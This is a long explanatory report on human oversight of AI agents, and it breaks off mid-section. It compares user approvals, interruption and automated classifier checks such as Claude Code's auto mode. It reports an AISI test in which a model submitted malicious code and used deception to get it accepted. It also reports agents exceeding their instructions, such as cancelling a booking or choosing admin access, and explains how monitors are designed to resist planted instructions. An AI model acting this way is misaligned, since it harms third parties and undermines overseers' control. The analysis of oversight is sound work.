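# Human supervision of AI agents: when people should intervene, and whether their oversight scales

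## What it means to supervise an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent works towards the goal it is given, often through dozens of actions that nobody specified in advance. Supervising an agent means watching that work and intervening when it goes wrong.

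*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight by the same two parts: people monitor a system's operation and output, and they intervene when judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The definition also requires oversight to be deliberate and carried out by designated, trained people. That requirement suits a hospital better than it suits someone using a personal agent at home. A personal agent acts for one user, with access to that user's accounts, files or money, and its supervisor is usually just the user who wanted a task done. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that when agents ask their users for approval, they blur the line between user and overseer.

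### How an agent works through a task

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent makes a plan, takes an action, checks the result, changes the plan if necessary, and repeats until it has finished the task or has to ask a person something. Four components make this possible: the model; a "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it; the tools, such as email or a calendar; and the environment, meaning the product in which the agent runs and the files and systems it can reach.

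Suppose Ines has a Friday flight to Lisbon and a hotel room for two nights. Her meeting there moves from Friday to 14.00 on Thursday, so she gives her personal agent the goal of moving the trip a day earlier, as cheaply as possible. The model turns this goal into a plan: find the booking, read the fare conditions, look for Thursday flights, change the ticket, move the hotel dates and correct the calendar. The agent's first action is to search her inbox. The result, a confirmation email, becomes part of the model's input and leads to the next action, opening the airline's site. There the agent finds two Thursday flights, one landing at 9.40 and a cheaper one landing at 13.10. It buys the cheaper one and turns to the hotel, whose site doesn't allow date changes on discounted bookings. The plan did not cover this, so the agent revises it to cancel the room and book another.

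In September, the travel-industry outlet Skift (2026) described Instinct, an AI assistant that books and rebooks trips from a text thread. United Airlines, however, announced in November that it was banning AI agents from making reservations for travellers, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026).

Ines has only fifty minutes to get from the plane to her meeting, and she has lost whatever she paid for the discounted room. No step produced an error message. The late flight is a silent defect, a mistake in finished work that triggers no alert. It happened because her request mentioned price but not arrival time. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". They attribute this gap to users letting the agent decide how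 to pursue a goal as well as carry out the work.

Something like the hotel cancellation may already have happened to a real traveller. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) describes a post on X by a user who asked Instinct to look up a flight's cancellation terms and found that it had cancelled the flight. The report is secondhand and rests on one user's account, but it illustrates the kind of mistake a supervisor is there to stop.

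### Five points at which the user can act

Ines had five chances to prevent or repair the damage. An intervention is anything she does at one of these points to change the agent's course, whether refusing, correcting, interrupting or taking over.

*Setting limits beforehand.* Before the agent starts, Ines can decide which accounts it may use and how much it may spend. Anthropic's products let users mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, so an agent may read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation. Passi and Singh call work at this stage steering, and divide it into configuration, which sets boundaries, and guidance, which supplies context. Ines could have avoided the late flight by telling the agent about the journey from the airport, if she had thought of it, but a spending cap would not have helped.

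*Approving the plan.* Some agents show the user their whole plan before acting. In Plan Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the user can read, edit and approve the plan. With such a plan, Ines might have seen "book the cheapest Thursday flight" and added "arriving before noon". She could not have seen the hotel cancellation, because it was added to the plan later. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single action.

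One form of supervision is approving single actions, where the agent sends a permission prompt asking the user to approve one specific action. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) breaks this step into four parts: the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer some context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. The context matters a great deal, since users would probably approve "Cancel this booking?" more readily than "Cancel this booking and lose €140?" The prompt also has to come before any irreversible action. Otherwise it only notifies the user, who can no longer control the outcome.

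Ines can also supervise by interrupting. She lets the agent run and watches its action trace, the record of its steps, ready to stop it or take over. The agent doesn't wait for her approval, and a payment takes about a second, so one could go through before she reacts. Passi and Singh observe that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it.

*Reviewing the finished work.* When the agent has finished, she can read the new itinerary, the receipts and the trace, though the trace takes patience to read. She has more information than at any earlier point, including the arrival time. But the money has been spent, and she can undo only what the airline and the hotel allow.

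Working programmers have arrived at much the same practices. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents and found four forms of oversight: setting up controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing its work afterwards. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, and all of them knew agents far better than Ines does, so the interviews are better evidence of what a diligent supervisor does than of what most users do.

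### In the loop and on the loop

When a human is "in the loop," the agent waits for that person's decision before it continues. When a human is "on the loop," the agent keeps working while the person monitors it and can stop it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The two arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If Ines falls asleep with a permission prompt on her screen, the agent doesn't buy the ticket, but if she falls asleep while watching the trace, it does.

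In a settings menu, requiring a person's approval before an agent acts can look almost the same as giving the person a chance to veto the action. Baum and Laux point to an influential scale of automation on which the two are adjacent levels, with a short time to veto counted as one step up in machine authority. They argue that the person's role changes in kind, because if the person doesn't respond, the computer goes ahead under the veto setting but not under the approval setting.

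By this test, Ines is in the loop when she approves a plan or an action, and on the loop when she stands ready to interrupt. She can be both at once if payments need her approval and she can interrupt everything else. Limits set beforehand and reviews done afterwards are harder to classify. Baum and Laux count them as on-the-loop control exercised before or after the task, since limits narrow what the agent can do before it starts and a later review mostly improves the next task. They acknowledge that "on the loop" classically means live monitoring.

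Mitchell and colleagues trace the term "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises grave actions, and to machine learning, where the person's responses help train the system. A user who clicks "approve" on a hotel booking may be doing all three.

### What a review can get right or wrong

Wherever it happens, a review comes down to objecting or approving, and the work is either wrong or sound. That gives four outcomes. Suppose that over some months Ines reviews 200 of her agent's actions, of which 10 are wrong:

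| | Ines objects | Ines approves |
|---|---|---|
| **The action is wrong** | Error caught: 7 | Error missed: 3 |
| **The action is sound** | Needless objection: 19 | Correct approval: 171 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops:

catch rate = errors caught ÷ (errors caught + errors missed) = 7 ÷ 10 = 70%

This measure leaves out the sound actions because, when errors are rare, overall accuracy makes inattentive supervisors look better than they are. Ines judged 178 of the 200 actions correctly, or 89%. Someone who approved everything without looking would have judged 190 correctly, or 95%, but caught none of the errors.

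The catch rate can mislead too, since a reviewer who objects to everything scores 100%. It therefore needs to be read alongside the false-alarm rate, the share of sound actions that the reviewer objects to. Ines objected to 19 of 190 sound actions, a false-alarm rate of 10%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies this reasoning to people checking AI-assisted work and warns that a test scoring only catches rewards reviewers for being suspicious.

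The reasoning comes from signal detection theory, a standard account of how people tell signals from noise. It separates the ability to tell wrong from sound (sensitivity, written d′) from the readiness to object (the criterion, c). With H for the catch rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For Ines, d′ is 0.52 + 1.28, about 1.8, and c is about 0.4, which means that she leans towards approving. Suppose a warier user reviews the same 200 actions and catches 9 of the 10 errors but objects to 57 of the 190 sound actions. With a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, this user's d′ is again about 1.8, but c is about −0.4. The warier user is about as good as Ines at spotting mistakes but objects more readily, which leads to two extra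 catches and 38 extra needless objections. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to study AI models as overseers.

Outside an experiment, Ines would not know her catch rate, because she can't count the errors she misses. Measuring it requires errors that are already known, which is why Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting some in an agent's output. It also requires many of them, since with only ten errors, one lucky catch raises the rate by ten percentage points.

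### How attention fails

Three familiar weaknesses can lower a person's catch rate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, as when Ines sees a tidy itinerary and never looks at the arrival time. Vigilance decrement means that people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they monitor for them. Approval fatigue means that people pay less attention after many permission prompts, until they approve by reflex.

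It is hard to choose between approving an agent's actions in advance and monitoring the agent with the power to stop it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop approval as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that turns into rubber-stamping as the volume grows. On-the-loop monitoring keeps the work moving but depends on people staying attentive, and their attention fades.

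### Two meanings of "scale"

Human oversight scales, in one sense, if a person can supervise more agent work, either because each task runs longer or because more agents run at once. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code is working on its own for longer stretches. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people cannot approve every action as chains of actions grow longer and more complex. It recommends that people make decisions at chosen points, according to how risky and how reversible the action is. Agents also start other agents, which multiplies the work to be supervised. A person's fan-out is the number of agents they can keep usefully at work at the same time.

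The other question is whether the overseer can tell if the agent's work is right. People build many AI systems to make better decisions than human experts would, as *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes, so the overseer may have to judge work they could not have done. The capability gap is how far a system's ability at a task exceeds its overseer's. Ines can see that 13.10 is too late once she looks. But if her agent were rearranging her pension under two countries' tax laws, she might read every step carefully and still not know whether it was right.

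Extra reviewers, or fewer and better prompts, ease the first problem, which is a shortage of time and attention. They help much less with the second, where the overseer lacks something else.

### Three positions and four questions

Researchers and companies have drawn three conclusions about how to supervise agents. The first is that users should correct their agents where the agents are weak. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes the context, preferences and expertise that people can add. The second is that automated checks should replace most human approval, with a second AI model reviewing the agent's actions. A second model already does this in Claude Code's "auto mode", according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The third, which Mitchell and colleagues defend, is that today's agents wear down the attention and skill that oversight needs, so developers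 must redesign agents around the people who oversee them.

These positions differ on four questions. When should a person step in? How much human time does supervision take, compared with the time the agent saves? Do people notice an agent's mistakes when they check its work? And does their oversight still work as AI systems improve?

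## The case for users correcting their agents where the agents are weak

Agents do some parts of a task well and others badly, while users know their own preferences, the circumstances of the task and how much a mistake would matter to them. Ines's agent could read fare conditions and compare flights faster than she could, but she, unlike the agent, knew how long it takes to get from Lisbon airport to her meeting. A user who helps only where the agent is weak should therefore get much of the benefit of doing the whole job by hand, for a fraction of the work.

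Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research built a system around this idea, which they describe in *Magentic-UI*. They acknowledge that agents at the time were worse than people at browsing, programming and research, but argue that people can still get productive work out of imperfect agents if each side contributes what it is good at. In one of their examples, a user asks for a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official one and edits the plan. Correcting the plan early matters because an agent can work for minutes or hours on a misunderstanding. The researchers also expect people to remain necessary when agents are more reliable, to settle unforeseen ambiguities and to keep control of their own affairs.

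A small amount of human help can greatly raise an agent's success rate if the agent's failures are concentrated in a few steps and someone knows which steps they are. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the agent never fails at eight of them but gets each of the other two right 70% of the time. Alone, it completes 49% of such tasks (0.7 × 0.7). A person who does those two steps without error raises this to 100%, while a person who takes over two of the easy steps leaves it at 49%. If the agent instead gets every step right 93% of the time, it completes about 48% of tasks alone (0.93¹⁰), and a person who takes over any two steps raises that only to 56% (0.93⁸).

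### CowPilot: a person with five seconds to object

*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of collaboration with a browser extension. The agent highlights the button or text field it intends to use next and explains why. This is on-the-loop supervision, because the agent goes ahead unless the person pauses or rejects the step, and the person has only five seconds to do so. A person who takes over can hand control back at any time, and the agent continues with a record of what the person did.

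Ou and colleagues tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, on 27 tasks from WebArena, a standard set of website tasks. Each model worked alone and with a person, and a person also worked without an agent.

| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
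| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama 8B with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, the person performed 15.2% of the steps and the success rate nearly doubled. That comes to 1.2 human steps per completed task, compared with about 11 for a person working alone. With Llama, which was weak nearly everywhere, the person had to do almost half the steps and still completed fewer tasks than without the agent.

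Three of the paper's authors played the users, which weakens the result more than the small number of tasks does. People who have built an agent know how it tends to fail, which is what ordinary users are least likely to know. The six-point lead over a person working alone also amounts to fewer than two of the 27 tasks, and Mozannar and colleagues cite many studies in which people and AI together do worse than they would separately. Finally, the 15.2% covers only the steps people performed and leaves out the time they spent watching the other steps, five seconds at a time.

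The errors were easy to see. People mostly stepped in when the agent kept repeating the same invalid action or did something plainly wrong, such as opening the "Customers" tab to look for an order. They would have had more trouble catching an agent that found the wrong order and reported it confidently.

### Magentic-UI: a helper who waits for questions

In Magentic-UI, the agent drafts a plan in ordinary sentences and starts work only after the user has accepted or edited it. During the task, the user can take over the browser and the agent can ask questions. A filter sorts each action by whether the user could undo it. Scrolling never needs approval, uploading a file always does, and for actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether approval is needed. So even in a system built to keep people involved, an automated check determines much of what they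 are asked to review.

Mozannar and colleagues instructed the agent to interrupt as little as possible and to ask for help only after its own attempts had failed. They had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile, so they arrived at this rule by trying the system out. Predicting when users will want to intervene is a separate research problem.

To measure how much a user's help improves the system's performance, the researchers tested it on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, file reading and sometimes programming. One question asks for the check digit that a botanical database number would have if it were an ISBN. GPT-4o ran the agent, and a second language model simulated the user. In one version, the simulated user was o4-mini, a stronger model than GPT-4o. In the other, it was GPT-4o with a human-written solution plan for each question and instructions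 to guide the agent without revealing the answer.

The agent answered 30.3% of the questions correctly on its own, 42.6% with the stronger stand-in, and 51.9% with the informed one. It asked the stronger stand-in for help in only 4.3% of tasks and the informed one in 10%, typically once or twice per task. People score about 92% on GAIA, so the informed stand-in closed roughly a third of the gap between the agent and a person.

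The stand-in helped more than those percentages suggest. It also commented on the plan before the work began, and the informed version had to supply the final answer in 18% of tasks because the agent had none. That version had access to the solution plan, so some of the 22-point gain may come from the stand-in doing the task itself. Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can also step in unasked. But real users get busy and bored, and they seldom have a worked solution, so the 22-point gain could as easily be too high an estimate.

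GAIA questions also have a single correct answer, so the experiment tested the value of know-how but not of preferences. The evidence on preferences comes from a smaller study in which 12 people used Magentic-UI for an hour. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They often edited the agent's plans, usually to add their own preferences. One participant found that the agent had wrongly assumed the visitor came from outside Washington State, which affects the price.

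Participants also left some errors uncorrected after noticing them. One received five of six recipes and decided that was "probably good enough". This is a fair example of the user's advantage, since only the person who wants the recipes can judge whether the sixth is worth more effort. Another participant had relevant knowledge but didn't use it. They noticed that the aquarium prices didn't come from the official website and trusted them anyway.

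### Where newer agents still fall short

Both experiments are old by the standards of the field. In July 2025, the month Magentic-UI appeared, the leading autonomous system on GAIA's public ranking already scored 80% on the benchmark's test questions, more than a weaker agent had scored with a helper. Helping an agent find the right tab or search term is no longer useful once a newer model can do it alone.

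Agents still show many weaknesses on longer and more realistic work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how often agents complete real freelance projects, which clients had paid for, at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

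That is a large improvement in 13 months, but the best of these agents still falls short on nearly six projects in ten. The index also leaves out information that matters for the complementary-strengths argument, because a client can't tell from a finished project's score which part went wrong or whether a short correction would have saved it.

People who know agents well still seem to step in often. According to Collab365's *Long AI jobs still need human review checkpoints*, OpenAI found that its researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. The account is secondhand, and an intervention doesn't prove that the agent would have failed without it. A researcher may have had a better idea halfway through.

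### What users' expertise adds

The largest body of evidence on what users contribute comes from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. The study used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and about 20% of the decisions on how to carry out the work.

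People here acted at a higher level than in CowPilot, where a person might correct a single click. Each of their prompts set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The fact that people kept the planning decisions doesn't show that Claude was bad at planning. They may have kept them because they cared about the outcome.

The model also rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating measures knowledge of the subject more than programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice when it mishandles one at the end of the month.

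Anthropic's strictest measure, "verified success", requires the model to judge that the user achieved their goal and to find hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or an explicit confirmation. Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, against 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Everyone did worse in troubled sessions, those with errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, but the experts' success rate went from about double the novices' to nearly four times it (15% against 4%). Novices also abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

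These figures fit the argument well, especially since a correcting user's role is to help the agent recover from trouble. Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working grasp of the subject may be enough. A background in software mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

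The study cannot show that expertise caused the success. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, and adjusted for whether the user worked in software, but experts may differ from novices in other ways. A bigger problem is that the expertise rating depends partly on whether the user tends to correct Claude or the other way around, so a session that goes badly could make its user look like a novice. The direction of the result is believable, but the size of the gap is less certain.

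### A reviewer who refused

A person's refusal can also stop an agent from harming others. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used deception to try to get it accepted. A human reviewer rejected the code. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off, so the test differed from ordinary use.

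The code could not enter the project without a person's approval, and this reviewer, who was not the agent's user, refused it. The case is therefore good evidence for keeping people at points where they can reject an agent's work, but weaker evidence that users will catch their own agents' mistakes.

It also doesn't fit the idea that an agent mainly lacks information, such as the context users are supposed to be best at supplying. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, though, it often described such an attack as harmful.

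### How vendors assign the duty to users

OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026. Its *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working between conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) tell users to set a goal, link the dot to the relevant apps and decide how much it may do alone. The dot can then bring its results back for review. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users can also give feedback, redirect the work and pause the dot at any time.

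Some of the approvals come at specific moments. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need the user's approval. Users are well placed to make these decisions because each is a single choice about their own money.

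The general duty to review an agent's work is vaguer. *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026), a critique by the design firm AI Guild Blue, reports that Dots came with a warning that they can make mistakes and that users should always review consequential work. The firm objects that this assumes users are equally attentive at all times. The warning also leaves users to recognise which work is consequential, which may be obvious for a payment but much less so for an email that a dot drafts from a misread calendar.

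OpenAI's dots are a harder case for the argument than CowPilot. The company promotes them as assistants that find ways to help before the user asks, so a dot may begin a task before the user has had any reason to consider where it might go wrong. But OpenAI doesn't rely on users alone. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists "a separate check before dots act" among the safeguards, along with rules that users can write themselves.

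### When the weak spots move

The main objection to this approach is that users may not know where their agents are weak, and that what they learn goes out of date. The 12 people who tried Magentic-UI were unsure what it could do and had to learn by trial and error. One did not clearly understand how the system worked and admitted to being lenient with its plans as a result. These participants were new to the system, but a new model puts experienced users in a similar position. In the Claude Code data, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. A user who learned in October to expect a certain kind of bug might have been checking for the wrong thing by April. The gap between 41% and 21% on the Remote Labor Index suggests that someone who switches models faces the same problem immediately.

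An agent can point users to its weak spots by asking for help, but only where it detects a difficulty, so its requests won't reveal silent defects. In Magentic-UI's tests with the informed stand-in, the agent asked for help in 10% of tasks and failed 48% of all tasks, so at least 38% failed without a request for help. Its instructions discouraged questions, and a design that asked more might do better. Five of the 12 participants wanted more clarifying questions when a task was underspecified.

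A better reply is that much of what users contribute doesn't depend on knowing the agent. However capable the next model is, Ines will still know better than it does whether an early flight is worth another €60 to her. Her advantage may shrink, since OpenAI says a dot draws on ChatGPT's memory and learns how its user likes to work. But it will not disappear, because people change their minds and face situations that no record of their past choices covers. To make this kind of correction, users need to see the choice before the agent makes it, and the plan edits in the 12-person study suggest that people readily make corrections when they can.

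Knowledge of the task offers some protection too. The accountant in Anthropic's example can check the month-end figures without knowing how the model tends to fail, and can still do so when the model changes. But people also give agents the jobs they understand least. If Ines delegated her pension, she could still decide how much risk to accept, but she probably wouldn't notice if the agent misread a tax rule.

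## The case for replacing routine approval with automated checks

Users can correct an agent only while they are paying attention, and approval fatigue makes them less attentive. The case for automated checks is that a second AI model should handle routine approvals so that people review only the exceptions.

The companies that sell coding agents base this argument on how their users behave. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and these rules were often broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*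 (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff let its coding agent, Codex, run every command beginning with "python" without approval, which is enough to run almost any program.

Most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless, so even a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The 97% figure therefore doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get tired, approves around 99% of the requests it receives. The 39% figure is hard to compare with the 97% figure, because people may reject a plan when they would prefer something else, but they are unlikely to have a preference about whether Claude may list the files in a folder.

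Users' settings are better evidence. A safeguard that half its users have partly disabled protects them less than it appears to. An automated check only has to be better than the supervision people actually give, which in many sessions is none.

### How auto mode handles an action

Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026, when it released a preview of auto mode, Claude Code's automated check. It opened auto mode to all users in July, and on 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

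Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code checks the actions Claude proposes. It first applies the user's own rules, so commands the user has forbidden stay blocked, and commands the user has asked to approve still need approval. Auto mode sets aside only the rules that would let almost any code run unchecked. Actions that change nothing, such as reading or searching a file, go ahead. So do edits to files inside the project, because programmers keep earlier versions and can review the changes. A separate model, the classifier, checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere on the computer, and starting further agents.

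The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the list of actions Claude has taken or is about to take. Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also withholds the results of earlier actions, because a web page or file might contain instructions planted by an attacker. (A different check scans those results before Claude reads them.) The classifier therefore lacks some relevant context. For example, if Claude tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the job's number or made it up.

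The review has two stages. In the first, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Anything it flags goes to a slower second stage, in which the model reasons before deciding. Anthropic tried both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

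Anthropic tells the classifier to block some actions whatever the user says, such as sending private data to an outside destination. Other destructive actions can go ahead if the user's message describes that exact action. For example, Claude may overwrite the shared history of the code if the user asks for that, but not if the user just asks it to "clean up the repo". By the same standard, Ines did not authorise her agent to cancel a discounted hotel room when she asked it to move her trip. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the classifier caught the mismatch.

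When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the block. Claude may find one or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If there is no one to ask, the session ends.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Claude can now do much more than write code. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), it has been able to send email and manage calendar events through Microsoft 365 since July, where an organisation permits it. But the safety data Anthropic published in August covers only Claude Code.

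### Similar checks at OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor, each have a check called Auto-review. OpenAI describes its version in *Auto-review*. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes Cursor's version, which is the default for new users.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actions reviewed** | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, a restricted area of the computer | Actions that allow rules and the sandbox don't already cover |
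| **What the reviewer reads** | User's messages and the agent's actions | User's messages, plus the agent's visible messages, actions and results | The action in context, plus any project files it opens |
| **When the user is involved** | If Claude asks, or after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | If the agent asks, or after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | After some blocks; about 7% of conversations have an interruption |

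The designs differ most in what the reviewer reads. Cursor's classifier can open a script before the agent runs it, while Anthropic deliberately limits how much its classifier reads. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) treats the choice of what to show the reviewer as an open problem for everyone who builds such checks. A reviewer with too little information can't judge the action, but more information costs more to process, takes longer and gives an attacker more chances to mislead the reviewer.

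Trębacz and colleagues use an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions to show how few questions reach the user. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user in manual mode, but the automated reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found another way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user answered 3 questions instead of 720.

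All three questions came from actions that the reviewer had denied. If one of the 713 approved actions was harmful, nobody asked the user about it. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 reviewed actions are dangerous, and the check blocks nine of them along with four harmless ones. The user may hear about some of those 13 and can approve the harmless ones, but the tenth dangerous action goes ahead without a prompt. A person who sees only blocked actions can correct the check's false alarms but not its misses, so the case for this arrangement depends on how many dangerous actions the check catches.

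### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence is a study of how people and auto mode judged the same commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

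The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Person refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 |

Adding a permission prompt on top of auto mode's classifier would have achieved almost nothing with these reviewers. If a person and auto mode had both reviewed every command, and either could have stopped it, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. People caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed (6 of 116), which is lower than their overall rate.

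The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but some of it may come from differences between testers, since those who clicked fastest would have reached 50 prompts soonest.

Testers who had seen few prompts still missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue doesn't explain the high initial miss rate. Showing people fewer prompts would probably not be enough to make them good reviewers. This casts doubt on the idea that people will handle exceptions well once a machine has taken over routine approvals.

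The experiment has several weaknesses. Anthropic was evaluating its own product and had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and could reasonably have assumed that the test environment contained nothing worth protecting. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

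Each tester also saw only one planted error, always a plainly dangerous command. The experiment therefore didn't cover subtler mistakes such as Ines's late flight, which a check for dangerous actions isn't designed to notice. Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate from the experiment for either people or auto mode, and a catch rate can mislead without one. The earlier test on employees' sessions suggests that the classifier rarely blocks harmless actions, but that test used different actions and an earlier version of the classifier.

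None of these weaknesses seems large enough to account for a gap of 75 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that auto mode stops obviously dangerous commands more often than people clicking through prompts do, but much weaker evidence about how many such commands a developer would stop at work.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose users had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live company database. Harm scoring 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at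 every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These are shares of the flagged sessions, so a difference in how many sessions are flagged could produce the gap even if the two modes were equally dangerous. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each mode cause serious unrequested harm, all of which the safety system flags. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harmful ones make up 6.3% of them. If it flags 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because they run longer and include more suspicious-looking activity, the harmful ones make up only 2.4%. Anthropic has not published the numbers that would rule this out.

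Users also chose which mode to use. Auto mode was still a preview, so its users may have been more experienced, or may have kept their riskiest work in manual mode. Either would make auto mode look safer than it is. Or they may have saved auto mode for long, ambitious tasks, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

A user's standing rules also apply in manual approval mode, so some of the harmful actions may have gone ahead without a prompt. The 6.3% therefore can't be taken as the failure rate of people who look at what they approve. The comparison is between two ways of using Claude Code, and attentive human review may have played little part in either. It is still useful to a company choosing a default, because the company has to plan for the rules its users have actually written.

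### How auto mode does in other tests

Auto mode does worse when the right answer is less obvious. In Anthropic's earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

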